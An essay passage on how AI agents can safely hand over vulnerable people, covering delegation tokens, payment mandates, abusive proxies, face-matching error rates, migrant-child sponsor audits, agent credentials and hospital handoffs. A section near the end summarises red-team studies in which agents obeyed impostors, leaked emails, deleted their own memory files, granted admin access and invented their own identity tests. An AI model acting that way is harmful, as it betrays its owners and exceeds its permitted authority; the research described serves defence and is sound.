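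To cancel a receipt, someone publishes a signed notice in the log, and the software that checks receipts should get it within a minute. Harmless actions already under way, such as reading a file, may finish, while destructive ones must stop at once. This works well for a payment, but it doesn't cover what to do if a receipt is cancelled while a woman is getting out of a car.

The May draft also seems inconsistent about who can cancel a receipt. One passage allows the user, the operator or a designated platform authority to do it, while another requires the private key that signed the receipt. Under the second rule, even if a court had just removed the daughter, nobody could cancel her receipt without her key.

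*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system, the ChainIT Authority Protocol, that separates lasting authority from permission for a single act. An organisation keeps a record of who may act, for what purpose, within what limits and with how many approvals. Before each transaction, the system checks the current record, then issues a single-use credential for that transaction. If the court removes the daughter at noon and someone updates the record, a payment at five past twelve should fail. The paper is the vendor's account of its own product, which is designed for organisations making payments rather than for families.

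Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) covers purchases made while the user is away. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the user signs an "open" mandate before leaving, which sets constraints and includes the agent's public key. The owner of the empty flat could allow one plumber's visit for up to £150. When the agent finds a plumber, it signs a "closed" mandate for that exact purchase and presents both mandates. The merchant and the payment companies check that the purchase meets the constraints, and must use fixed code rather than a language model to do so. The agent can't present another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the last one, which prevents it from approving several purchases on one permission.

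| | Dalugoda's token | Nelson's receipt | Blackburn and colleagues' credential | AP2 mandate, user away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who grants permission | A named human, through an issuer's key | The user, with their own key | Someone with authority in the organisation's record | Usually the user, through a trusted screen |
| How long it lasts | 24 hours by default | A stated window | One transaction | As short as the task allows |
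| Passing it to another agent | Same scope, recorded at each hop | Strictly narrower each time | As the original grant allows | Outside the specification |
| If authority ends early | Wait for expiry or close the session | Publish a signed cancellation | Update the record | Short expiry limits the damage |

The clinic can't yet assume that a car company's software will read any of these. According to O'Reilly's article, whose author is developing a competing token, none of the emerging approaches has reached mainstream adoption. Dalugoda cites an index of 30 deployed agent systems in which only one signed its requests cryptographically. AP2's website says work on the payments protocol will continue in working groups at FIDO, an industry alliance that sets login standards.

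### A father, a daughter and two separated parents

All of these designs work best when a competent adult signs for their own affairs. AP2 relies on a screen that obtains the user's informed consent, and Nelson has the user review the instructions before signing. The designs suit the owner of the flat, who understood the mandate when he signed it and can read the receipts when he gets home. They suit children and people with dementia less well, because somebody else has to sign or the signer's understanding may not last.

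Suppose a father wants his six-year-old daughter's aunt to collect her from school. He signs a token, which his agent sends to the school. The school can check that his key signed it, but the signature doesn't show that he is the girl's father or that no court has restricted him. Nelson's draft defines the user as the person whose own authority and resources the agent uses. The father could put his daughter's name in an optional field, but software that doesn't recognise the entry must ignore it.

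Schools already have a partial solution, because they record a child's parents and any court orders when she enrols. The school could add the father's public key to that record after seeing his identity card. From then on, a token signed with that key would be at least as good as a phone call from him, and harder to fake. The token would be reliable mainly because a person had checked at enrolment who he is and what he may decide. A car company that has never met the family would have to make the same checks or find someone it trusts who has made them.

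Suppose the woman with dementia signed a durable power of attorney six years ago, when she understood it well. The law keeps it valid because she can no longer sign another. Delegation tokens, by default, expire within a day or so in case someone steals them, so a token she signed six years ago would have been useless within a week.

Her agent therefore needs both the power of attorney, as the lasting authority, and a short token that the daughter signs under it for each trip. Blackburn and colleagues come closest to this by separating a standing record from a single-use credential. But somebody has to enter the power of attorney in the record, note what it covers, and keep that entry up to date. The Act creates no register where an agent could check whether her mother has revoked the power or a court has suspended it. The agent could ask the daughter to certify each month that her power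 is still in force, as section 119 lets a bank do, but a dishonest daughter might not report a change.

Once the mother loses capacity, letting her keep signing with her own phone would be dangerous. Her key makes mathematically valid signatures whether she understands the request or a visitor has pressed her finger to the sensor. Nelson recommends hardware that makes a private key very difficult to copy, but this doesn't help if the visitor is holding the phone. Her agent should therefore stop treating her key as sufficient for large decisions. It can still ask her what she wants, and her answer matters even if it no longer authorises a transfer of money.

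A shorter loss of capacity is easier to handle. A patient who signs a 24-hour token at nine, before the doctor sedates her at ten, has in effect made a small durable power of attorney. The token lets the agent arrange her trip home while she is asleep, as she presumably intended.

Separated parents pose a different problem because both may have real authority. The mother might sign a token naming an aunt to collect their son on Wednesday, while the father signs one naming himself. Both signatures are valid. The agent can't sensibly obey the newer token, because either parent could sign another a minute later. Some systems would also unintentionally let one parent override the other's refusal. Zhou and Zhang describe VERA, a method that lets an agent keep its access as long as one independent chain of permission remains. If the mother withdrew her permission for the aunt, the father's permission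 would be enough to preserve the agent's access. This may be right for an office assistant with two managers, but it is a bad rule for collecting a child when one parent has refused.

The agent should start from the court order or the parents' written agreement. If Wednesday is the father's day, he can choose who collects his son that day without asking the mother. If he also wants to arrange the pickup on Thursday, which is her day, both parents must sign the change. Until they do, the agent should keep to the existing arrangement and tell both parents. This will sometimes be wrong, for example if the father wants to collect the boy on Thursday because the mother is drunk. The agent can't reliably judge that from two signed messages, so it needs to pass the disagreement to a person, such as a teacher who can keep the boy at school while she makes some calls.

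### When the proxy is the abuser

Suppose the daughter is stealing from her mother. She holds a genuine power of attorney and signs with her own key. She tells the agent to take her mother to a boyfriend's flat and give him the house keys. The boyfriend is the named recipient, his identity card matches, and every signature is valid. The handoff may look safer than one in an honest family that forgot to update its records. A nurse who felt uneasy about him might still let the mother leave because the token was verified.

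This is a strong objection because none of the protocols treats the signer as an attacker. Dalugoda considers people who forge, steal or alter tokens. Nelson considers a dishonest operator and a stolen key, while AP2 treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker. These are reasonable threats to plan for, but more cryptography against them won't reveal that the authorised person is acting in bad faith, and it could even help her. For example, if the daughter forbids any contact with her brother, an operator that follows Nelson's rules can't override the prohibition.

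The law partly shares this weakness. According to NCCUSL's comments, most proxies are family members with built-in conflicts of interest, such as shared property or an expected inheritance. Yet a bank must generally accept a proxy's document without investigating her. An agent worsens this weakness, because it may carry out hundreds of instructions that are never seen by a clerk who knows the mother.

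One response is to require two people to approve. With Dalugoda's protocol, the daughter would issue a token, the brother would issue another that refers to it, and the receiving software would check both tokens and the link between them. But the daughter's token is valid by itself and has no field for requiring a second approval, so the software would have to get that rule from somewhere else. Blackburn and colleagues put such rules in the authority record, which seems safer because the daughter can't avoid the requirement by leaving out her brother's token.

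Requiring two approvals would be tiresome for families and sometimes harmful. NCCUSL advises against naming joint proxies in most cases. Unless the document says otherwise, each can act alone, so two people could misuse the power instead of one. Requiring them to agree makes the power harder to use, especially if they live far apart or dislike each other. The brother may be on a flight when his mother's scan finishes early, leaving her to wait in a corridor. His approval also wouldn't protect her if he were involved in the theft. It makes more sense to let the daughter arrange ordinary trips alone and to require a second approval for a new address, a new recipient or a large payment.

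Another reply is to limit what the proxy can do. The Act limits powers over gifts and inheritance because they can easily empty an estate. By default, it also stops proxies who aren't a parent, spouse, child or other direct relative from using their power to give themselves an interest in the principal's property. An agent could add limits that the mother chose while she was well. She might list the five people who may take her home, and require the consent of her doctor or an old friend to add anyone else.

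Such a list will go out of date. Two of the five people may have died, and the best candidate may be a carer she met last year. The mother can't relax the rule now, because she no longer has the mental capacity she had when she made it. So someone else needs to be able to change the limits, and that person will have some of the power she was trying to withhold from her daughter. Choosing someone who doesn't stand to inherit would remove at least one motive for abuse.

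The remaining safeguard is outside review. Under the Act, a court can examine a proxy's conduct at the request of the principal's relatives, caregiver or guardian, a protective agency, or anyone else with a sufficient interest in the principal's welfare. A business asked to accept the power of attorney can also go to court. NCCUSL comments that court review may often be the only way to detect and stop abuse of someone who has lost capacity.

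Courts are slow and expensive, though, and a relative has to suspect something before asking for help. Fewer people can directly demand to see the proxy's accounts, because the Act also protects the principal's financial privacy. An agent could make suspicion more likely by sending a short notice to an independent person whenever the daughter adds a recipient or changes an address. The mother could choose that person when she signs the power of attorney, and the agent should refuse to remove them on the daughter's word alone. The notices would cost little, but they would tell the chosen person, perhaps an old friend, about hospital visits that the mother might have preferred to keep private. That person might also misunderstand a notice and report an honest daughter.

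The same person could help when the mother protests. If she says she doesn't want to go with the boyfriend, the agent should raise her objection with someone other than the daughter before releasing the mother. The daughter is the proxy, and if she is abusing her mother, she can answer every objection by saying that her mother is confused.

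## Checking that the recipient is the right one

Suppose the daughter can't get home in time and names her brother as the recipient. When the car arrives, a man of about fifty is waiting at the kerb. He may be somebody else. He may be the brother, but the daughter withdrew her permission an hour ago. Or he may be the brother and still have her permission, but be too drunk to help their mother up the steps.

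The agent has to check the recipient's identity, permission and fitness separately. A driving licence can show that he is the brother, but not that his sister still wants him there. The agent can phone her to confirm that, but she can't see whether he is fit. If the agent records either check simply as "verified", the car may treat a matching face as proof of all three.

Permission can also lapse between the check and the handoff. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a queued message, which the agent may no longer have permission to send if a contact changes or somebody withdraws an approval. The car should therefore check whether the brother still has permission just before it opens the door, even if the agent checked that morning.

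Fitness is the hardest of the three to automate. The agent could ask the brother whether he has been drinking and whether he can stay until his sister gets home, but he may not answer honestly. A human companion in the car would be more likely to notice a problem. The distinction between fitness and the other two matters for software too. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes that banks keep an agent's identity credential, which establishes who is acting and with what authority, separate from a profile of its reliability.

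### How well people match faces to photographs

Many identity checks, including the airlines' check at the gate, depend on a person comparing a face with a photograph. People are bad at this when they don't know the face. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching*, tested 30 officers at the Sydney passport office who routinely made such comparisons and had on average more than eight years' experience. Students brought numbered cards to the officers' desks. The officer typed in the number, saw a photo of either that student or a similar-looking one, and had ten seconds to decide whether the photo matched.

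The officers wrongly rejected 6% of the valid photos and accepted 14% of the false ones. Experienced officers did no better than recent recruits. White and colleagues suggest that one reason is a lack of feedback, because an officer who accepts an impostor rarely finds out.

The test was in some ways easier than real life. The valid photos were only a few days old, and each false one came from a group of 17 students of the same sex. A real impostor can choose a document more carefully. Modern passports are hard to alter, so an impostor may instead travel on the genuine passport of somebody who looks similar, according to *Use-inspired basic research on individual differences in face identification*. Within a family, an impostor might use a sister's driving licence.

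Older photographs led to more errors. Two years later, White and colleagues asked 27 officers and 38 students to compare new pictures of people with two-year-old photos of them and with the photos on their current official ID. Participants recognised only 71% of the genuine pairs, though they rejected 89% of the false ones. Faces change, so a check against an old photo is more likely to turn away the right person. An agent could reduce this problem by asking the daughter for a recent picture of her brother instead of relying on his licence.

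Later work doesn't suggest that people have improved. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* cites error rates of up to 20% even with high-quality photos taken in uniform light, and reports that people catch fewer impostors as a long session goes on or when they have to hurry. But individuals differ a great deal. On tests where guessing would score 50%, some of White and colleagues' participants made no mistakes and others scored below 70%. The researchers recommend choosing staff for their ability to match faces, which seems more promising than the training most of these officers had already taken.

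The results of face recognition software depend on how people use it. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, a program searched a database of passport photos and listed likely matches, and a person made the final decision. Untrained reviewers were wrong on more than half the lists, and passport officers who reviewed an average of 60 such lists a day did no better.

The car's task is easier because it only has to compare the man at the kerb with one picture. Face-matching software usually gives the two images a similarity score, and its operator decides how high the score must be to count as a match. A stricter setting accepts fewer impostors but rejects more rightful recipients. A family needs to know how often each error occurs, which a single advertised accuracy figure doesn't show.

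### Codes, calls and copied voices

A code removes the need to check a face. The daughter could choose a four-digit PIN, give it to her brother and set the car to require it. If she picks it at random and the car allows three attempts, a stranger has a 3 in 10,000 chance of guessing it. But a correct code shows only that the person entering it knows it. The brother may have written it on the fridge, or told it to a caller who claimed to work for the car company. Sending a new code to his phone for each trip limits the damage from an old leak, but it also lets anyone holding his phone pass the check.

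A code word has the same weakness, and a child may give it away if an adult asks confidently enough. It works better if each side has to prove its identity. The car could first show the brother a word that the daughter chose for it, and he would then give his own. This would give him some protection against a fake car or caller trying to collect the code.

A digital driving licence is harder to forge than a plastic one because the issuing authority signs it, which lets the car detect any change to the name or picture. The car still has to check that the man presenting the licence is its holder. If it accepts an unlocked phone as proof, a relative who knows the passcode can impersonate the holder. If it compares the man's face with the picture, it can make the errors described above.

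Impersonation is more dangerous at a distance, because software can copy a person's voice from recordings and generate live video of their face. The neighbour at the kerb could hold up a phone on which the daughter appears to say that everything is fine and her mother should get out. The agent should ignore that call, without trying to judge whether the face is real, and ring the daughter on the number it already has, as Delta's staff do when an unexpected adult comes for a child.

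The call-back is a good defence because a copied voice doesn't give the impostor control of her phone. It can still fail if he has stolen the phone or persuaded the phone company to move her number to his. For a new recipient or address, the agent could also ask her to approve the change in an app on a device she registered earlier. That would help if he has taken over her number, but not if he has her unlocked phone.

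### Ten impostors in 10,000 collections

Suppose a car company handles 10,000 collections, 10 of them attempted by impostors, and its photo check has the same error rates as the Sydney officers. The check would pass 14% of the impostors, or 1.4 on average, and refuse 6% of the 9,990 rightful recipients, or about 600 people.

The check is useful because it stops more than eight out of ten impostors. But it refuses about 608 people, of whom fewer than nine are impostors, so nearly 99% of refusals are false alarms. After a refusal, the agent should therefore check in another way while somebody looks after the woman in the car, and shouldn't treat the refusal as evidence of a crime. Old photographs would make the problem worse. If the check recognised only 71% of rightful recipients, as in the later Sydney test, it would turn away about 2,900 of them.

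The real figures could be worse for another reason. About half the photos in the Sydney experiment were false, while impostors here are one in a thousand. Employees who handle about 70 false alarms for each impostor they stop may start accepting people without checking carefully.

Suppose the company adds a code that 10% of impostors know and 2% of rightful recipients forget. Requiring both checks gives quite different results from asking for the code only when the photo check fails.

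| Rule | Impostors who get through | Rightful recipients refused |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 10 | 0 |
| Photo only | 1.4 | 599 |
| Photo and code, with unrelated errors | 0.14 | 787 |
| Photo and code, when one relative passes both | 1.0 | 787 |
| Code only if the photo fails | 2.3 | 12 |

If the two checks' errors are unrelated, an impostor passes both with a probability of 0.14 × 0.10, or 1.4%, so about one gets through in every 70,000 collections. Requiring both checks also leads to nearly 200 more refusals of rightful recipients.

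The errors may well be related, though. Suppose one of the ten impostors is the brother's twin, whom the family has barred from the house. He looks like the picture and has known the family's code for years, so he passes both checks every time. The overall rates can still be 14% and 10% if about 4% of the strangers pass the photo check and none of them knows the code. But one impostor in ten now passes both checks, about seven times as many as multiplying the two rates would give. Adding the code reduces the number who get through only from 1.4 to 1.0 out of ten, because it mostly stops strangers whom the photo check would already have caught.

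A company that measures each check separately would miss this. It would report 14% and 10%, multiply them, and promise customers far more protection than they have. A call to the daughter would add more protection than the code does, because the twin can't use his face or his knowledge of the family to answer her phone.

Asking for the code only after a failed photo check lets almost all the rightful recipients through, but it also gives every impostor a second chance. That may be reasonable when someone is collecting a parcel. For the woman with dementia, the second check should be the agent's best one, probably the call-back. If only 1% of impostors could defeat the call-back, about 1.5 impostors would get through instead of 2.3.

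### An audit of sponsors for migrant children

The American government faces all three questions when it releases migrant children who arrived without a parent. The Office of Refugee Resettlement (ORR), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), places them with adults called *sponsors*, usually parents or other relatives. The *ORR Unaccompanied Alien Children Bureau Policy Guide* describes how a case manager collects documents and recommends a decision, a case coordinator reviews the same information, and a federal specialist decides. Sponsors have to prove who they are and how they know the child. Background checks, and in some cases a home visit, are meant to show whether the sponsor is fit to look after the child.

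In February 2024 the HHS Office of Inspector General published an audit of this work, *Gaps in Sponsor Screening and Followup Raise Safety Concerns for Unaccompanied Children*. It covered 342 cases from March and April 2021 (The Washington Times, 2024), when many more children than usual were arriving and ORR had rewritten its rules to release them faster. The audit found that 16% of the files had no documentation for at least one required safety check. ORR had released some children before the results of FBI fingerprint or state child-abuse checks arrived, and for 19% of those children nobody ever added the results to the file.

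In 35% of the files, the auditors questioned whether the sponsor's ID was legible. Fox News' *NYC schools open with 21,000 migrant children attending* reports that some images were blurry or lacked a visible hologram, which raised doubts about forgery. A face-matching expert could do little with such an image. Software could easily fix this fault by rejecting an unreadable scan while the sponsor still has the card in hand.

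ORR is supposed to call each child and sponsor between 30 and 37 days after release. It did not call on time in 22% of cases, and the late calls came after about 122 days on average, according to Fox News. In 18% of cases, the file contained no record of the calls. These calls matter because a child who has gone to the wrong home may have no other chance to tell an official.

The audit did not show that children came to harm. Its lead analyst, Haley Lubeck, said there was no evidence that the gaps led to unsafe placements in the sample, Hesson reports for Reuters. Some staff may have done checks without filing the results. But late and undocumented follow-up also makes harm harder to find, so the lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring. An HHS spokesperson told Reuters that the department had faced an "unprecedented influx" and had already dealt with most of the problems.

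ORR's parent agency has since carried out five of the auditors' six recommendations. The most basic one is still open. It calls for safeguards to make sure that staff carry out and document every required check before a child leaves. A computer system could block a release until every field is complete, but staff under pressure may fill in a field without doing the check. The system should therefore require the result itself, such as the reference number of a fingerprint report.

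### Stricter checks and longer stays

The Trump administration tightened the rules in 2025. According to the National Center for Youth Law's *Second Amended Complaint* (2026), filed for families suing the government, ORR began requiring specific identity documents in March and specific proof of income in April. It also expanded DNA testing of sponsors who claim to be relatives. The agency that oversees ORR told Texas Standard that earlier policies had put speed before safety and that the new ones addressed common kinds of sponsor fraud (*The Trump administration has all but stopped reuniting detained migrant children*).

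Sponsor fraud was a real problem. Attanasio and Seitz (2025), in *Trump's rules slow the release of migrant children to their families*, reported that prosecutors had charged a man with luring a 14-year-old girl from Guatemala and falsely claiming she was his sister to become her sponsor. Under the previous administration, ORR had also released some children to adults who made them work illegally or who gave plainly false IDs and addresses. A DNA test would expose a false claim of kinship more reliably than a birth certificate, but it wouldn't show whether a real relative intended to exploit the child.

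The new checks also turn away rightful recipients, because the list of accepted documents in effect tests immigration status as well as identity. The Office of Refugee Resettlement accepts a Canadian driving licence as proof of identity, but accepts a Honduran passport only with American immigration papers. A Honduran mother in the country illegally may be unable to qualify, even if her passport is genuine and a DNA test confirms that she is the child's mother. Headquarters can make exceptions for parents, case by case.

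Children now wait much longer to be released. The Office of Refugee Resettlement's *Data* gives an average stay of 30 days in the year to September 2024, and 173 days for children who left in October 2025. Attanasio and Seitz reported an average of 217 days for children released to relatives in April 2025, compared with 35 under the previous administration. The Senate Finance Committee, in a fact sheet critical of the health secretary, put the average at 194 days in March 2026. These figures cover slightly different groups, but all show stays several times longer than before.

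It is harder to say how much of the rise comes from the checks. DNA testing generally takes at least two weeks, and one mother waited a month for an appointment, a long delay but much shorter than 173 days. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration toughens restrictions on families trying to reunite with migrant children* (2025) noted that the exact cause was unclear, though some researchers blamed the stricter policy. Far fewer children are arriving, so a larger share of those who leave now have already waited a long time. Verification also can't explain the delays lawyers described in late 2025, when they said they mostly couldn't get children released even to sponsors whom ORR had cleared, according to Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported ORR pauses release of minors in custody*.

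Some rightful recipients may never come forward. ORR dropped a rule that had barred it from sharing information about sponsors with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), and The Texas Tribune describes ICE documents in which agents said ORR had helped them find and arrest a relative of two children. *New Alexandria facility set to be hub of child deportations* (Boyd-Barrett and Rayasam, 2026) describes a nine-year-old girl from El Salvador whose mother, Carmen, was applying to get her back when immigration officers arrested her. Mother and daughter were apart for nine months before the government deported them both. A parent who hears of such a case may decide not to apply, and she would not appear in any count of refusals. An agent's checks could also deter people, though less strongly. If the car company keeps a scan of every face at the kerb and shares it with the police, some honest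 neighbours will stop offering to help.

Even an approved sponsor can't be sure how long the approval lasts. Law360's *DC Circ. Vexed Over Migrant Kid Sponsor Approval Timeframe* reports that the government's lawyer would not tell federal appeals judges in Washington, even when they narrowed the question to a matter of hours. An agent needs to know before the trip when an approval expires. For example, the daughter's approval of her brother could last until nine that evening, unless she cancels it sooner.

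In August 2026 the government proposed further requirements for evaluating sponsors, as Gervasini (2026) reported in *Bishops say proposed rules risk extention of migrant child detention*. The case for them would be stronger with an estimate of how many dangerous sponsors each new check is likely to stop and how many suitable families it will delay. As in the car company's example, the number of refusals alone isn't enough to work out either figure.

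### Identity credentials for software

The recipient may be another agent, as when the clinic's software passes the woman's trip to a car company's system. An agent has no face to compare, and anyone can copy a program. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards, reports that the usual response is to identify an agent the way large computer systems already identify their own running programs, or *workloads*.

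In SPIFFE, a common standard, the car company's computers confirm which program is running and where, and then issue the program a signed document containing a name that looks a little like a web address. When the clinic's software connects, the car company's agent proves that it holds the matching private key, and the clinic checks the document's signature against an authority it trusts. The exchange can take a fraction of a second. A delegation token can then show what the agent has permission to do.

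A name in a certificate is of little use if nobody is responsible for the agent it identifies. *AI Identity* cites one proposal for a registry that records an owner for every identity, and another for credentials that bind an agent to the person or organisation that owns it. The clinic would then know whom to ring if the car didn't arrive.

The simplest way for an attacker to defeat these credentials is to register a company with a name similar to the car company's and obtain a valid certificate for it. The clinic can prevent this by storing the car company's exact identifier in advance and checking certificates against it, rather than accepting any certificate with a plausible name.

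An attacker can also steal a credential from a compromised agent. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) recommends tying each credential to the workload that received it, so that a thief can't use it on another machine. But this protection is only as strong as the process that confirms each workload's identity. If an attacker can get that process to identify his own program as the car company's agent, he can get a new credential without stealing one.

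The agent may also have changed while keeping the same name. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) points out that SPIFFE identifies where a program is running, not which AI model it uses, so a company could have a careful model approved and later replace it with a worse one. The paper proposes combining a cryptographic identity with a fingerprint of the model, a record of how it normally behaves, and a time-limited link to a responsible human. Unexpected behaviour would then count as evidence of a swap. This partly checks the agent's fitness as well as its identity, although ordinary updates could also change its behaviour and set off false alarms.

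### Agents that obeyed people who were not their owners

An agent also has to recognise the person giving it instructions. If a stranger can impersonate the daughter, he can name himself as the recipient and pass every later check of the recipient's identity.

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested this with AI agents that had email accounts, a chat server and control of their own computers. Each agent had an owner, who had set it up and had authority over it. For two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make the agents misbehave. The agents carried out most requests from people who weren't their owners, unless the request was obviously suspicious. One researcher invented an urgent problem and got an agent called Ash to hand over a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him, and then the full text of nine.

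Another researcher changed their display name to "Chris", the name of Ash's owner. In the channel where the two had been talking, Ash detected that the account's permanent ID had not changed, and refused. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash could not see the earlier conversation there and accepted the name without checking. It deleted the files that held its memory and instructions, and gave the impostor administrative access.

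A simple defence is to store the owner's permanent ID and check it in every channel. Shapira and colleagues note that this is harder when an agent works across several services that have no ID in common. Ordinary software should compare the IDs before a message reaches the language model, because an urgent story can't change the result of a fixed rule.

These were case studies on models from early 2026, so they can't provide an error rate. One agent rejected more than 14 variations of a message containing false administrator commands, explaining that "fake authority tags don't grant authority". Several researchers also failed to impersonate an owner before one succeeded, but a single success is enough for an attacker, who can keep trying.

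Language models can also be too willing to invent a test. *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026) describes users who told models that they were their developers. The models correctly replied that they couldn't verify this, but when asked to devise a test, some wrote the questions, decided what would count as a good answer, marked the answers and declared the user verified. At the kerb, an agent might ask the neighbour what the mother's favourite song is and accept any confident reply. It should use only tests whose answers somebody gave it beforehand.

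Even a sound identity check can make an agent less careful. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) examined how displayed identities affect agents that coordinate the work of others. Proving that the identities were genuine increased the final harm in every setup tested, because the agents gave more weight to a proven name. Hiding the names helped on most measures. Forcing a check of the work before the agent acted on it also helped in at least one setup. A clinic's agent can't entirely hide the car company's name from itself, but it can confirm that the car has the right address before the woman gets in.

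In the hardest case in *Agents of Chaos*, the agents seemed to do well. A researcher emailed two of them, claiming to be their owner, Andy, and saying that a thief had taken over his chat account. Both agents refused to believe him. To check, they messaged Andy's chat account and took the reply that it was still him as proof. The account was safe, but a thief in control of it would have given the same answer. The two agents also reassured each other, although both were relying on the same account.

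If the email had been true, Andy would have had no way to regain control, because the agents rejected every other proof he could offer. The daughter could lose her phone in the same way, an hour before her mother's scan ends. She could prepare by giving the agent the number of someone who can meet her in person, such as her husband or a colleague. If the agent gets a message that a thief has her phone, it should stop accepting changes from that phone and ring that person before deciding whom to believe.

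## Passing on what the recipient must know and agreeing who is responsible

Suppose the man at the kerb passes every check. He is the brother, his sister still wants him there, and he is sober. But nobody has told him about their mother's tablet at six. He helps her indoors, makes her tea and leaves at half past five, thinking his sister will be home any minute. She won't be back until eight, and she thinks he is staying all evening.

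The clinic knew a fact that never reached the brother, and he and his sister each think the other is looking after their mother. Better identity checks would fix neither problem. A fuller message might fix the first but leave the second, because he could read about the tablet and still assume that his sister will be back to give it.

### The five parts of I-PASS

Doctors face both problems at every change of shift. One of the best-studied remedies is *I-PASS*, developed by researchers at North American children's hospitals. The outgoing doctor covers the same points for each patient, aloud and in writing, and the letters in the name stand for the handoff's five parts.

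When handing over a four-year-old boy with pneumonia, the doctor starts with *illness severity*, or how sick he is, so that a colleague taking on eleven patients knows whom to see first. The *patient summary* covers why he came in, what has happened since and the current plan. The *action list* gives the outstanding jobs, such as checking a blood result at nine. *Situation awareness and contingency planning* covers what might go wrong and how to respond. "If his temperature goes above 39, ring the senior doctor" is more useful here than "keep an eye on him".

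Researchers who assessed the written documents did not accept a blank action list. If there were no jobs to do, the doctor had to write that. Software should follow the same rule, because a blank field could also mean that an agent forgot to fill it in.

The last part is *synthesis by receiver*, or read-back. The incoming doctor restates the main points, and the outgoing doctor corrects any mistakes. Without this step, the outgoing doctor doesn't know what her colleague understood. Read-back can miss errors in the original message. If the clinic's agent wrongly tells the brother that the tablet is due at seven, he will repeat the same wrong time. Read-back also won't recover a fact the sender left out, unless the recipient thinks to ask.

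### What happened when hospitals adopted it

Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, tested I-PASS in nine children's hospitals and departments in the United States and Canada. They counted errors for six months, spent six months introducing the programme, then counted again for six months at the same time of year. Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Errors that harmed a child fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100. Handing over a patient still took about two and a half minutes.

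A before-and-after study can't rule out that something else, such as staffing or a computer system, improved in the meantime. But the rate of unpreventable harm hardly changed, so the children probably weren't just healthier in the second period. The hospitals also started the programme at different times, which makes a single outside event a less likely explanation. The nurses who collected the data knew whether the programme had started, but the two doctors who classified each incident did not.

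The study also can't show which part of the programme worked, because the hospitals introduced the five headings along with workshops, role-play, feedback from senior doctors and a publicity campaign. An agent that copied only the headings would leave out most of what the researchers tested.

Errors did not fall significantly at three of the nine hospitals, although handoffs had improved there too. Medication errors, which made up nearly half of all errors at the start, did not fall significantly overall. So even a good handoff at the clinic may not ensure that the woman gets her tablet.

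*Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2023) reports a later study of the programme in 32 hospitals, including wards for adults. The share of spoken handoffs that usually or always included all five parts rose from 20% to 66%. Junior doctors reported 47% fewer cases in which a bad handoff had harmed a patient. The doctors' reports are weaker evidence than the 2014 incident reviews, because the doctors knew about the programme and about four in ten did not answer the survey. Several of the researchers own part of a company that trains hospitals in handoffs, although a separate team of statisticians analysed the data.

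In a less encouraging randomised trial, Jorro-Barón, Suarez-Anzorena and colleagues (2021) introduced I-PASS to children's intensive care units in Argentina in a random order and compared units already using it with units still waiting. Staff followed the handoff structure much more closely, but the rate of preventable harm was 60.4 per 1,000 patient-days both with and without I-PASS. The uncertainty range runs from a 26% fall to a 34% rise, which just excludes a fall as large as the one in 2014. Intensive care differs from an ordinary ward, so the two results don't directly contradict each other, but the trial shows that better handoffs don't always lead to less harm.

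*Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) reports the same pattern among orthopaedic surgeons. Eighteen months after the programme began, the surgeons' written handoffs were still better on eight of nine measures, but readmissions and urinary infections had not changed significantly. Many other things affect those outcomes, so they may be too crude a measure of handoff quality.

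In *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality reviewed ten studies of I-PASS and concluded with moderate certainty that it improves patients' outcomes. *Physician inpatient handoffs* (2025), a systematic review of efforts to improve doctors' handoffs generally, found mixed results and few randomised trials. I-PASS probably helps, but how much is uncertain.

The agency's review covered only handoffs within one hospital unit, where both doctors have similar training and can read the same records. The brother doesn't have that training and can't read those records. Starmer and colleagues acknowledge that handoffs from hospital to outpatient care need further study, and a handoff from a clinic to a relative at the kerb is even less like those anyone has tested.

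### What one agent fails to tell the next

When one AI agent passes work to another, a designer has to decide how much of the first agent's information to include. Sending the whole conversation preserves the most information, but the mention of the tablet may be hard to find among forty messages about parking, and the car company receives medical details it doesn't need. A summary is shorter, but the agent writing it may lack information about what the next agent will have to do. An instruction such as "collect one passenger at four" best protects the woman's privacy but omits almost all the other information.

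In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) describe magelab, a framework they built for experiments on teams of agents. Each agent has its own conversation with the underlying model and can't see the others' conversations or reasoning. It can share information only by sending a message or writing to a file the others can open. If the clinic's agent worked this way and learned from a nurse that the woman was unsteady on her feet, the car's agent would have this information only if the clinic's agent put it in a message or a shared file.

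Common standards for connecting agents leave similar gaps. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects a model to outside tools and data, while Google's Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents find one another and track shared tasks. Tomašev and colleagues note that MCP passes on results but not the intentions or reasoning behind them. In A2A, the receiving agent can report that a task is blocked, but there is no structured way to negotiate the task's scope beforehand. A2A also treats a task as complete once the receiving agent marks it complete. The car could therefore mark the task complete when its door shuts, even if the woman is alone on the pavement.

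*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and colleagues, 2025) covers a broader range of failures. Srinivasan and colleagues summarise its taxonomy as three groups: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and gaps in checking the work. The clinic's trip could fail in each of these ways. The booking form may have no space for a recipient's name. The car's agent may use an old address from its own records for "home", while the clinic's agent uses the new one. Or nobody may check that the brother met the car.

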